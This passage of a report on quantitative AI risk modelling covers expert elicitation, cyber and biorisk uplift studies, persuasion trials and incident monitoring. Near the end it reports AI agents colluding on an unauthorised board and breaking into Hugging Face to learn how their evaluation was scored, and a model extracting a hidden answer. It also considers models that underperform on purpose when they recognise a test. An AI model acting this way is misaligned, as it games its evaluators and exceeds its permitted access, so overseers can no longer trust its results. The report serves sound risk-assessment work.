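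That range describes uncertainty about the yearly average, and individual years would vary more. Even if the analyst knew that the average was exactly 1.8, and each attempt was independent, about 16% of years would have no successful attack.

### Fault trees, event trees and costs

A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An event tree starts with an initial event, such as a stolen password, and works forwards through what could happen next. Both can represent alternative routes. Suppose the group in the example has a 0.2 probability of getting into the network by phishing and a 0.375 probability of getting in through a software flaw. If it can try both independently, its chance of getting in is 1 − (0.8 × 0.625), or 0.5.

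SaferAI places small trees of this kind inside a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which others. Analysts can then add a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, and update the estimates when new evidence arrives.

Cost-based risk models estimate how much time, money and expertise each step takes. Murray and colleagues cite Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), who identify the steps that consume at least 10% of an attacker's resources and measure how much AI reduces the resources needed. Success probabilities can miss these savings. Suppose criminals almost always manage to research their victims, but need two weeks to do it. AI that cuts the work to an hour barely changes the probability of success at that step, but it may allow far more attacks. SaferAI's method has to capture this effect through the number of attempts. It uses probabilities because they have the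 same meaning in every field, whereas an analyst who adds up resources must first convert money, time and knowledge into a common unit.

### How experts supply the numbers

Attackers do not publish their failure rates, and victims often keep quiet about attacks, so many inputs to risk models must come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists. In the Delphi method, the classic form, experts answer separately, learn what the others answered and why, and then revise their estimates, often over several rounds.

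SaferAI uses a variant called IDEA ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"). Each expert studies the question and makes a private estimate, discusses the estimates with the group, and then makes a second private estimate. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and let the experts share evidence. They do not have to agree, because the organisers combine their final estimates mathematically.

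For each quantity, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence. They see the scenario, the baseline figure, similar past cases and a description of the benchmark task. In the SaferAI studies, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) also questioned the experts' reasoning during the discussion.

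The method of pooling experts' answers can matter as much as the answers themselves. If three experts put a probability at 0.6 and two put it at 0.3, the average is 0.48, which none of them believes. In its later work, SaferAI instead picks one expert at random for each run of the simulation and uses all of that expert's figures. This preserves the disagreement in the final distribution and avoids mixing a pessimist's estimates with an optimist's in the same run.

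### The Cybench pilot

SaferAI first tried to link benchmark scores to probabilities in March 2025. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) covers one step of a cybercrime group's attack on a large company, the development and deployment of malware. The baseline, from an earlier study with professional forecasters, was a 25% chance of success without AI.

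The experts considered five Cybench tasks. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in 7 minutes and the hardest in 330. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss, and two and a half minutes to revise their estimates. The workshop lasted two hours.

The organisers invited twenty people and eleven accepted, but only seven answered every question. The organisers then excluded two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating. On average, the remaining experts thought that the AI models of the time would raise the group's chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. They thought that a model that could solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

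That wide range comes mostly from a disagreement between the two discussion groups. For the fourth task, which had taken the fastest human team 244 minutes, the final estimates were 55%, 60% and 60% in one group and 33% and 33% in the other. The group with the higher estimates reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The group with the lower estimates thought that the puzzles were too tidy to reveal much about real malware development, which involves many connected problems, and that few criminals would know how to use the model well.

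The experts' opinions were not fully independent either. One member of the higher group first answered 40% on that task, then moved to 55% after hearing from colleagues who had said 55% and 60%. The change may have been a sensible response to good arguments, but the result looks more like two independent opinions than five. Some participants also felt that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty raised their estimates.

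The percentages therefore deserve little weight. The pilot's more useful finding is that the experts disagreed about what the benchmark measures. Adding more puzzles of the same kind would not settle that disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend tests that more closely resemble the real activity, including uplift studies.

### Nine risk models of cyberattack

The December 2025 cyber study was larger, but human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of its nine scenarios, the ransomware attack on a small firm. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. Each participant had to make 50 sets of estimates per round, one for each of ten quantities at five levels of AI capability.

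For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in place of the panel. They gave it five personas with different backgrounds in cybersecurity and asked each for estimates and reasons. A human specialist then checked the results for implausible values.

The researchers also ran the language model on the ransomware scenario, so its estimates can be compared directly with the human ones. Its probabilities were within 6% on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were as much as 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the humans expected much larger increases in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

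The study considered two levels of AI capability. The first was the best performance available in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench and an OpenAI system solved 12.5% of BountyBench. The second was a hypothetical AI that could reliably do every task in both benchmarks. Expected losses rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios at the October 2025 level, and rose again at the hypothetical level. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from a larger number of attackers, and in others it came mainly from a higher chance of success or more damage per attack.

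Amateur phishing showed the largest increase at the October 2025 level. This is plausible because language models write persuasive emails, but neither benchmark tests that skill. The estimate depends on the language model's general assumptions about what else an AI that solves hacking puzzles could do.

Expected losses fell in two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model's stated rationale was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also identify a statistical cause. The baseline figures had wide, lopsided ranges, and the language model often replaced them with narrow, symmetrical ones. In the invented example above, shrinking the range for attempts from 20–100 to 25–35 would cut the average from 40 to 30 without changing the best guess. These decreases are therefore poor evidence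 that AI makes these attackers less dangerous.

All the estimates assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, so they leave out the effect of safeguards. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

### Estimates of biological risk

Biological attacks are much rarer than cyberattacks, so analysts have far fewer past cases to guide them. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3% at baseline and 1.5% assuming AI had gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

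If each such epidemic killed 100,000 people, the minimum in the question, an increase of 1.2 percentage points would mean 1,200 additional expected deaths per year. A median does not show how much the specialists disagreed.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) models a narrower threat using historical cases, expert elicitation and reference class forecasting, which estimates how likely an event is from how often similar events have happened. Righetti supposes that AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and that a study of the other parts of an attack also finds a significant effect. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Righetti equates this with about 10,000 expected deaths per year, which implies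 that the average such epidemic would kill roughly two million people. Six subject specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave similar median ranges, though all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

Both studies estimate that certain advances in AI would multiply the risk by five or six. This agreement is only weak support for the method, because the studies define the event differently and assume different advances. Both multipliers also rest on judgement, since nobody has observed an AI-assisted epidemic.

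### False precision

A critic could object that a figure such as 1.5% looks like a measurement when it is an informed guess. Jackson and colleagues' paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Some of them had a related worry, that adding detail to a risk model may not make it more accurate when the data are poor. Every extra step needs another estimate, and the longer calculation may only look more rigorous.

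Defenders of numerical estimates reply that vague words hide uncertainty without reducing it. A company that predicts a "significant" increase in cybercrime can claim to have been right after almost any outcome. If it predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the annual figures barely change, people can see that something was wrong with its reasoning. Numbers also show where experts disagree, as in the Cybench pilot.

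The reply holds if analysts publish the ranges and reasons along with the central estimate. A report that gave only the average for the pilot's fourth task, about 48%, would have omitted the most important fact about it. Where evidence is very limited, analysts can use broad bands instead. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that does this and records the assumptions behind each band.

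### Steps that depend on one another

Multiplying probabilities seems to treat the steps as independent, which they rarely are. A group skilled enough to break into a network is also more likely than average to be able to take over an administrator's account. AI capabilities also tend to rise together, so a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.

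SaferAI addresses this by asking experts for the chance of each step, assuming the attacker has completed the previous one. In the worked example, 0.4 should then be the chance that a group already inside the network takes over an administrator's account. If attackers can reach a step only by completing all the earlier ones, and the experts answer the question as asked, multiplying the figures gives the right result even though the steps are related.

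This does not account for links between the other quantities. If AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, more criminals will want to attempt them. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely. In one, AI is very useful, so there are 40 attempts, each with a 9% chance of success. In the other, it doesn't help, so there are 20 attempts, each with a 3% chance. Multiplying the averages, 30 attempts and 6%, gives 1.8 successes, as in the worked example. But the two outcomes produce 3.6 and 0.6 successes, which average 2.1. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet measure this connection.

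Adding every possible connection is impractical. Jackson and colleagues point out that five quantities have ten pairs that might be related, while ten quantities have 45. Each connection needs its own estimate, and those estimates might introduce more error than they remove. The workshop participants did not settle how many to include. It seems sensible to start with the ones most likely to change a decision, such as the link between success and the number of attackers.

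### Missing scenarios

SaferAI's nine scenarios cannot cover every cyberattack. The selection favours attacks that have happened before, so it could miss an AI agent that spreads by itself through a new kind of target. The calculations also assign no probability to routes that the analysts have not listed. For these reasons, participants in the 2026 workshop suggested that many current risk models give only a lower bound on total risk.

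Murray and colleagues reply that entirely new kinds of attack will probably account for a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. This is reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, where past years are a fair guide to the next one, but less convincing for rare disasters. The method's ranges describe uncertainty about average harm, so they can understate the risk when a few extreme events cause most of the damage. The researchers recommend modelling such events separately. For an AI system that escapes human control, no historical record exists to guide the choice of scenarios.

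The term "lower bound" can also mislead in the other direction. Missing scenarios may make the total too low, but the estimate for any one scenario may be too high because it assumes that every attacker uses AI without restriction. A regulator checking whether the total risk is below some limit would need to correct for both errors. They matter less to a company comparing two defences against the same attack, which only needs to know which defence reduces the risk more.

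### Scarce experts and artificial ones

Few people understand both AI and a field such as virology or malware development, and those who do are busy. One SaferAI risk model can require up to a month of part-time work from each expert. The nine experts in the cyber study were a convenience sample, chosen because they were available.

Adding experts would not necessarily improve the estimates. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as people who recognise that they might be wrong would do. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert estimated that AI would reduce a quantity to a third of its baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline figure.

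Skilled general forecasters are one alternative. They are used to thinking in probabilities but may not understand the technical details. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* provides some evidence in their favour. It compared predictions with the results of a randomised laboratory trial, and superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. However, this was one trial, and predictions of its results are easier to check than predictions of an epidemic.

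Language models are cheaper than human experts and can produce thousands of estimates. Murray and colleagues found that their estimator's answers differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points when they switched between two benchmarks that measure similar skills. But consistent estimates can still be wrong. In the cyber study, the estimator sometimes predicted that AI would help attackers less after solving a harder task, even though the prompt stated that the AI could also do all the easier ones. Estimates from its five personas also varied less than those from the human experts, perhaps only because one language model wrote them all.

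Using language models as estimators is also circular. Jackson and colleagues observe that the estimator is the same kind of technology as the systems whose risk it estimates, and that a more capable one might recognise the purpose of the exercise and bias its answers. Some workshop participants were concerned that the approach was new and lacked validation, though many wanted to know whether it could work. For now, language models seem suitable for finding the parts of a risk model that a human panel should spend time on, but not for replacing the panel.

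### Experts' record on AI progress

Experts have also been slow to recognise how quickly AI is improving. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's biological study expected AI to surpass human performance on the virology test only after 2030, but testing showed that it already had.

This mistake does not directly undermine the 1.5% estimate. The participants estimated how high the risk would be if AI had certain capabilities, and someone can do that well while being wrong about when AI would gain them. The mistake does mean that anyone who treated 0.3% as the current risk, because the capabilities still seemed distant, would have been using the wrong figure. But matching the virologists was only one of the capabilities in the question, so passing that test alone doesn't mean the higher estimate applies in full.

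A more serious concern is that people who misjudge what AI can do may also misjudge its consequences. The laboratory trial offers limited evidence on this. After seeing its results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, which suggests that AI had helped participants less than the forecasters expected. So forecasters underestimated AI's test scores but, if anything, slightly overestimated its practical effects. Raising every expert estimate to correct for past underestimates of AI progress could make that overestimate worse.

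The forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI, so they did not assume that risk rises in proportion to laboratory skill. Their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial and each other's forecasts. Convergence makes the estimates easier to use, but the forecasters would also have converged if they had all drawn the same wrong conclusion.

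### Checking a risk model

Nobody can yet test a risk model of AI-enabled catastrophe against past events, as an insurer can with a flood model, because no such catastrophe has happened. Jackson and colleagues report that there is no agreement on what should count as adequate validation instead.

Analysts can still check parts of a risk model. If an uplift study measures how much AI helps novice hackers with one step of an attack, they can compare the result with the experts' prediction for that step. They can also vary each input and see how much the model's output changes. In the worked example, halving the estimate for any one of the four steps halves the expected number of successes, so the analyst should spend the most effort on the step with the widest range of estimates. Finally, they can keep a list of assumptions and revise the estimates when one fails, for instance after the release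 of a much more capable AI model.

Workshop participants broadly agreed that the field will need several risk models with different structures, as climate science does. Two such models might produce very different estimates of annual damage but the same ranking of two safeguards. A developer could use that ranking to choose between the safeguards, but a regulator enforcing a limit on total risk would need to know the level of damage, on which the models differ.

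The workshop paper is not an independent review of the SaferAI method, because Malcolm Murray, the first author of the three SaferAI studies, and three of his SaferAI colleagues helped write it. But this also means that its doubts about lower bounds, unvalidated estimates and artificial experts come partly from people with good reason to want the method to succeed.

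## Uplift trials, incident records and monitoring after release

Some inputs to a risk model can come from observation instead of expert elicitation. Researchers can watch people attempt a task with and without AI, collect accounts of past harm, or study how people use a model after its release. All of this evidence can mislead an analyst who overlooks how it was collected.

### Control groups and primary endpoints

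Suppose 30% of novice hackers break into a practice network with help from an AI model. An analyst cannot tell how much the model contributed without knowing how many would have succeeded with only a search engine. An uplift study therefore needs a control group of people who attempt the same task without the model. The best studies assign people to the two groups at random, so that any difference in talent between the groups is due to chance.

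*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) relies on a much weaker comparison. It compares one beginner, who used an AI hacking tool on a reconstruction of a competition, with the previous year's 29 contestants. A good result might be due to the tool, but it might also be due to unusual talent, extra time or differences between the reconstruction and the original.

Researchers should also choose a primary endpoint, the main outcome by which they will judge the study, before they see any results. If AI made no difference and they measured 20 unrelated outcomes, there would be a 64% chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5% level. They could then report only that one.

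### A randomised trial in the laboratory

Laboratory uplift studies are rare, and most have been very small. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for example, describes a pilot in which Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no lab experience tried to make bacteria produce a peptide.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

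The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus not known to cause disease. Participants received no procedure and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The primary endpoint was completing the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

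| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary endpoint) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The groups differed by one person on the primary endpoint. The result is statistically compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer people finished. At the observed rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

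The researchers combined results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the primary endpoint. However, the AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, so some benefit is more likely than none.

The trial doesn't show that the models were safe or that they were dangerous. The interval includes effects large enough to matter, and an average across 77 students is weak evidence about the most capable person who might misuse a model. The work was also easier than a real attack in some ways. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let participants do the tasks separately, whereas an attacker would have to find the equipment and carry out the whole process.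 But participants were held back in other ways, because they could not study between sessions and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, although a photograph might have helped it to spot a problem.

The trial is evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn a typical novice into a competent virologist within eight weeks. Even if AI multiplied the completion rate by 2.6, only about 17% of novices would finish the core tasks. The trial also measured how well novices do without AI, which specialists had disagreed about. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to depend on hands-on teaching.

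### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

Many people attributed the small effect to tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from practice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, a later analysis of the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks, complicates that explanation. It looks at the DNA assembly task, which began with choosing the right fragments from a supplied set, a step that needs no manual skill.

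Laboratory skill may have been less of an obstacle than the figures from Hong and colleagues suggested. They recorded that 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials asked for the right ones, and only 12 completed the task, a success rate of 21% at the hands-on stage. But many of the 56 had asked for several fragments, only some of them correct. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong fragments in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong assembly method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41%.

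The 41% is an upper estimate, because people who chose badly might also have been worse at lab work. Still, the analysis makes the trial less reassuring about later models, since a developer can correct bad advice much faster than novices can acquire manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better. That finding concerns the quality of the advice, and only another trial can establish whether novices would now finish the work more often.

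The analysis came from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research organisation RAND. SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak had already argued in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience is a weak safeguard. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they claim that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic skills. The cell-growing results fit this claim, but the low completion rate for the core sequence fits it less well.

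AI has a much larger effect when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert baseline. The study was small, with groups of 10 and 47 people, but the effect was large enough to detect.

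Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. On a test of virology troubleshooting, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28% and the latest models alone 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Part of that gap may exist because the models tested alone were newer, but it suggests that many novices ignored good answers or failed to get them. An uplift study therefore measures a model together with its users' skill, which can improve while the model stays the same.

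### The speed of new releases

Hong and colleagues' results apply to models from mid-2025, and participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the findings as an estimate of the worst case. In reflections published by METR (2026), one of the researchers who ran the trial counted four frontier model launches while it was under way. The trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, whereas developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

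The post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model in between. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a leading biology benchmark, so the post describes a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money. Trials of expert teams would be harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no obvious way to score original research. Yet experts may be closer than novices to being able to cause serious harm.

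### A clear effect on persuasion

Persuasion is much easier to measure. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on opinions, people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a language model about a neutral topic.

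The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. In a separate experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6p over the control group, and AI raised it by 21.3p.

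This study compared AI with the people it might replace, which is the relevant comparison if a fraudster wants a machine to handle every conversation. It was not strictly an uplift study, because no persuader worked both with and without AI. The effect was easier to detect than in the laboratory study, partly because nearly every conversation produced a measurable change, whereas the laboratory study's primary endpoint depended on nine successes. The AI also did the persuading itself, whereas in the laboratory it could only help novices do the work.

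Even a clear effect in one setting may not hold in another. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, its advantage over debaters given extra coaching disappeared. A messaging platform that imposed such limits might therefore reduce the risk without changing the model. The participants were also paid volunteers, and the median conversation in the first study lasted 14 minutes. A political campaign might struggle to get voters to talk to a chatbot for that long.

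The effect also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. An analyst who used the AI's immediate figure to model an election several months away would overstate the effect of one conversation by a factor of almost seven.

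### Information that does not depend on one model

Analysts can learn a lot without testing a model or running an experiment. In the ransomware example, a literature review would show how criminal groups work and which steps usually defeat them. A market analysis would show what other models and hacking tools these groups can already get, which analysts need to know to estimate marginal risk. Interviews with investigators and insurers can reveal obstacles that nobody has written about, such as the difficulty of laundering a ransom.

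These methods have predictable weaknesses. Published cases over-represent criminals who were caught, and may be years old. A tool can be on sale without criminals using it. Interviewees tend to remember striking cases better than typical ones.

The Code of Practice also lists reviews of training data under this heading. Such a review might reveal tampering or detailed instructions for making malware. Removing those instructions would not prove that a model cannot make malware, because the model could combine harmless programming knowledge or learn from a document the user supplies.

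In 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued that specialised AI tools for biology, such as those that design proteins, call for risk assessment before anyone tests them. Smith, Rose and colleagues made the argument in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*. They did not extend it to general-purpose frontier models, for which they considered evaluations important.

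They argued that a test of whether a protein-design tool can create new toxins would be useless for a tool that assembles genomes, so evaluators would need many different tests. Evaluators also couldn't easily choose the riskiest tools, because universities and companies of all sizes build them, some of the best need relatively little computing power, and researchers do not know which steps most hold back someone making a biological weapon. A realistic test might also give attackers a recipe. Reading the literature and consulting experts costs less than testing, so analysts can cover many more tools and then test the few types that look dangerous.

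Later evidence supports that order of work but weakens the case for relying on experts alone. Specialists and skilled forecasters who had not seen the laboratory trial's results predicted that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The trial concerned general-purpose models, but it shows that experts can be wrong about practical biology.

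Smith and colleagues noted that biological tools take considerable technical skill to use, but that premise of the think tank's has also become less secure. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, AI agents can increasingly run some design work by themselves, which lets more people use these tools. A review that considered each tool separately would miss the risk from an agent that can operate several of them.

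The tools have also become more powerful. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes work by Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which AI models generated complete genomes, and 16 of the designs became working viruses that killed bacteria. A literature review can identify this type of tool as a priority for testing, but only after someone publishes the result.

The objections about cost and danger have weakened a little, at least in Britain. The government is putting £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, and Hong and colleagues showed that researchers can study a dangerous process using a harmless virus, with outside advisers deciding what is safe to publish. But a harmless substitute leaves some uncertainty about the real threat, and designing one for every type of biological tool would take a lot of work.

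### What incident records leave out

Incident databases collect reports of harm, and sometimes near misses, involving AI. They can reveal kinds of failure that no tester thought to look for, and they provide some evidence about severity. But reporting is mostly voluntary. A firm that has paid a ransom may keep quiet, and journalists prefer unusual stories to frauds like those already covered.

The databases also lack a denominator, the number of occasions on which something could have gone wrong, so they can't show whether incidents per use are rising. The dataset in *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) contains 346 incidents from the 18 months to October 2024 and 1,688 from the next 20 months, so the monthly number rose more than fourfold. Incidents per use would have fallen by more than half if monthly use of AI grew tenfold between the two periods, but more than doubled if use only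 doubled. More thorough reporting could also account for much of the rise in recorded incidents.

An unsuitable denominator can be worse than none. The same dataset includes 9,688 AI products from the earlier period and 755 new ones from the later period. Dividing incidents by products would make AI appear about 60 times more dangerous in the later period, but the increase mostly reflects how the researchers assembled their lists.

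Harm is also hard to attribute to AI. A convincing phishing email carries no reliable sign of who or what wrote it, so investigators miss many cases in which AI helped. In other cases, they find that a criminal used AI and blame it for an attack that would have happened anyway. These errors bias estimates of AI's contribution in opposite directions, and nobody knows how nearly they cancel out.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

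Some incidents are informative even without a rate. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

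Earlier evaluations had given some warning of this, since GPT-5.6 Sol had extracted a hidden answer during METR's tests in June. The July agents also sought information about how they would be evaluated, but they accessed another company's computers to get it.

Those earlier tests measured how a single agent handled a task, so they could not show that hundreds of agents would find a way to communicate and work together. The Shanghai AI Lab had tested groups of agents but declined to rate the risk from collusion. Testing the model also could not establish whether the barriers around a later evaluation would hold, because that depended on OpenAI's own systems.

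The incident also bears on METR's expectation that OpenAI would detect tendencies worse than GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did find that its own agents had probably been responsible, but only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, according to its incident report and press coverage the following month.

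The record shows what share of the agents took part, about 58%. That share is not the chance that a similar agent would attack a company, because these agents were in contact and influenced one another. The event is therefore closer to one incident than to 700. Estimating how often such incidents occur would require knowing how many comparable evaluations ended without one.

### Matching past incidents to new products

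A developer with a new product must decide which of several thousand recorded incidents are relevant to it. Tang and colleagues built RiskLens to rank them automatically. The language model GPT-4o first describes each product and incident in eight categories, such as the technology involved, the field of use and the type of user. RiskLens adds a fixed weight for each category that matches and more for similar wording, then converts the total into a score from 0 to 1. It shows the developer the five highest-scoring incidents.

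For an email marketing tool, RiskLens suggested a case where researchers used ChatGPT to write phishing emails that could get past spam filters. A simpler method that compared only the wording of the descriptions suggested a case where Amazon's Alexa proposed a dangerous physical challenge.

GPT-4o judged RiskLens's suggestion more relevant than the simpler method's in 86% of comparisons. But Tang and colleagues had trained RiskLens on relevance ratings from GPT-4o, so the test was not fully independent. One of the researchers checked 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which is somewhat reassuring. The advantage was almost the same, at 85%, for products from the following 20 months.

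Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people to assess a product's risks before and after using the system. The participants rated their revised plans more highly, but the study had no control group, so an extra hour of thinking might have produced the same improvement. In response to participants' comments, the researchers added 13 more categories, including existing safeguards and vulnerable groups.

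RiskLens is probably most useful for identifying risks, since it can remind a developer of something that went wrong elsewhere. It ranks incidents by relevance, which doesn't show how likely they are to happen again, and it can't include harms that nobody reported. Recording that a product has a safeguard also doesn't show whether the safeguard would have prevented the earlier failure.

### Watching a model in use

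After a model is released, its developer can estimate from usage data what analysts previously had to guess, such as how often people try to misuse the model and what share of those attempts get past the safeguards.

Harmful attempts are hard to count because they are rare. Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a model in a month, and 200 of those conversations include a request for help with ransomware. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will flag 180 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. Staff must then work out which 180 are harmful. They will also miss criminals who disguise their purpose or split the work between several companies' models. If the developer has published the weights, people can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see how they use it.

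Some developers publish threat-intelligence reports describing misuse their investigators have found and accounts they have closed. These reports are good evidence of methods that criminals are trying, but they don't reliably show how common misuse is. Skilled offenders are less likely to appear in them, and a company that hires more investigators will find more cases even if nothing else changes.

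Outside evaluators bring different skills and have fewer reasons to want a reassuring answer. Project Naptime got far better results from GPT-4 Turbo than an earlier test had by giving it better tools. The SecureBio and RAND analysis shows that access to data can matter as much as access to a model, since the notebooks changed the explanation of a published result. Hindustan Times reports that Google DeepMind is looking to give the new British laboratory access to its frontier and scientific models. But outsiders can see only what the developer lets them see, and they usually start after the model is in use.

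That delay matters most when the harm is irreversible. A developer can tighten the filters on a model it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall published weights or stop an epidemic that has already spread. The METR post therefore recommends relying on later trials only where the developer can meaningfully reverse the release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable.

Monitoring also gives little warning of rare disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of biological risk, specialists put the annual chance of a major human-caused epidemic at 1.5% or less, with or without more capable AI. A year without such an epidemic is very likely either way, so it would be little evidence of whether AI had raised the risk.

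More frequent events can still correct a risk estimate. Within weeks, a developer might learn that users bypass a safeguard five times as often as testers did, or that most harmful requests come from a group it had not considered. It can use that information to protect the current model and choose better tests for the next one. This works only if the developer has a remedy ready. Recent filters for biological and chemical requests probably took teams of engineers months to build, according to METR's post. METR advises companies to develop such safeguards before the evidence shows they need them.

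## Weighing different kinds of evidence together

Laboratory trials, incident records and usage data all leave gaps, just as tests and expert estimates do. Several weak methods can still support a stronger conclusion than any of them could alone, but only if they bear on the same claim and are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

Findings that seem to conflict often concern different claims. In the biology studies, AI helped novices a great deal with computer-based problems but made no clear difference to whether they finished the core laboratory tasks. An analyst shouldn't average these results, because a risk model of a biological attack would use the first to estimate whether novices could work out what to do and the second to estimate whether they could do it by hand.

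Tests that could all be wrong for the same reason are harder to spot. A developer might test a model for ransomware skills with a question set, an agent task and a red team, and find little each time. If the model underperforms on purpose whenever it recognises a test, all three would find little even if it were dangerous. The same could happen if one team ran all three with poor scaffolding. Records of real misuse tend to miss skilled offenders, but a model that underperforms only in tests would not distort them.

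Safeguards can share a weakness too. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. A hospital with two backup generators does not meet that goal if both draw fuel from the same tank.

### Two reassuring findings

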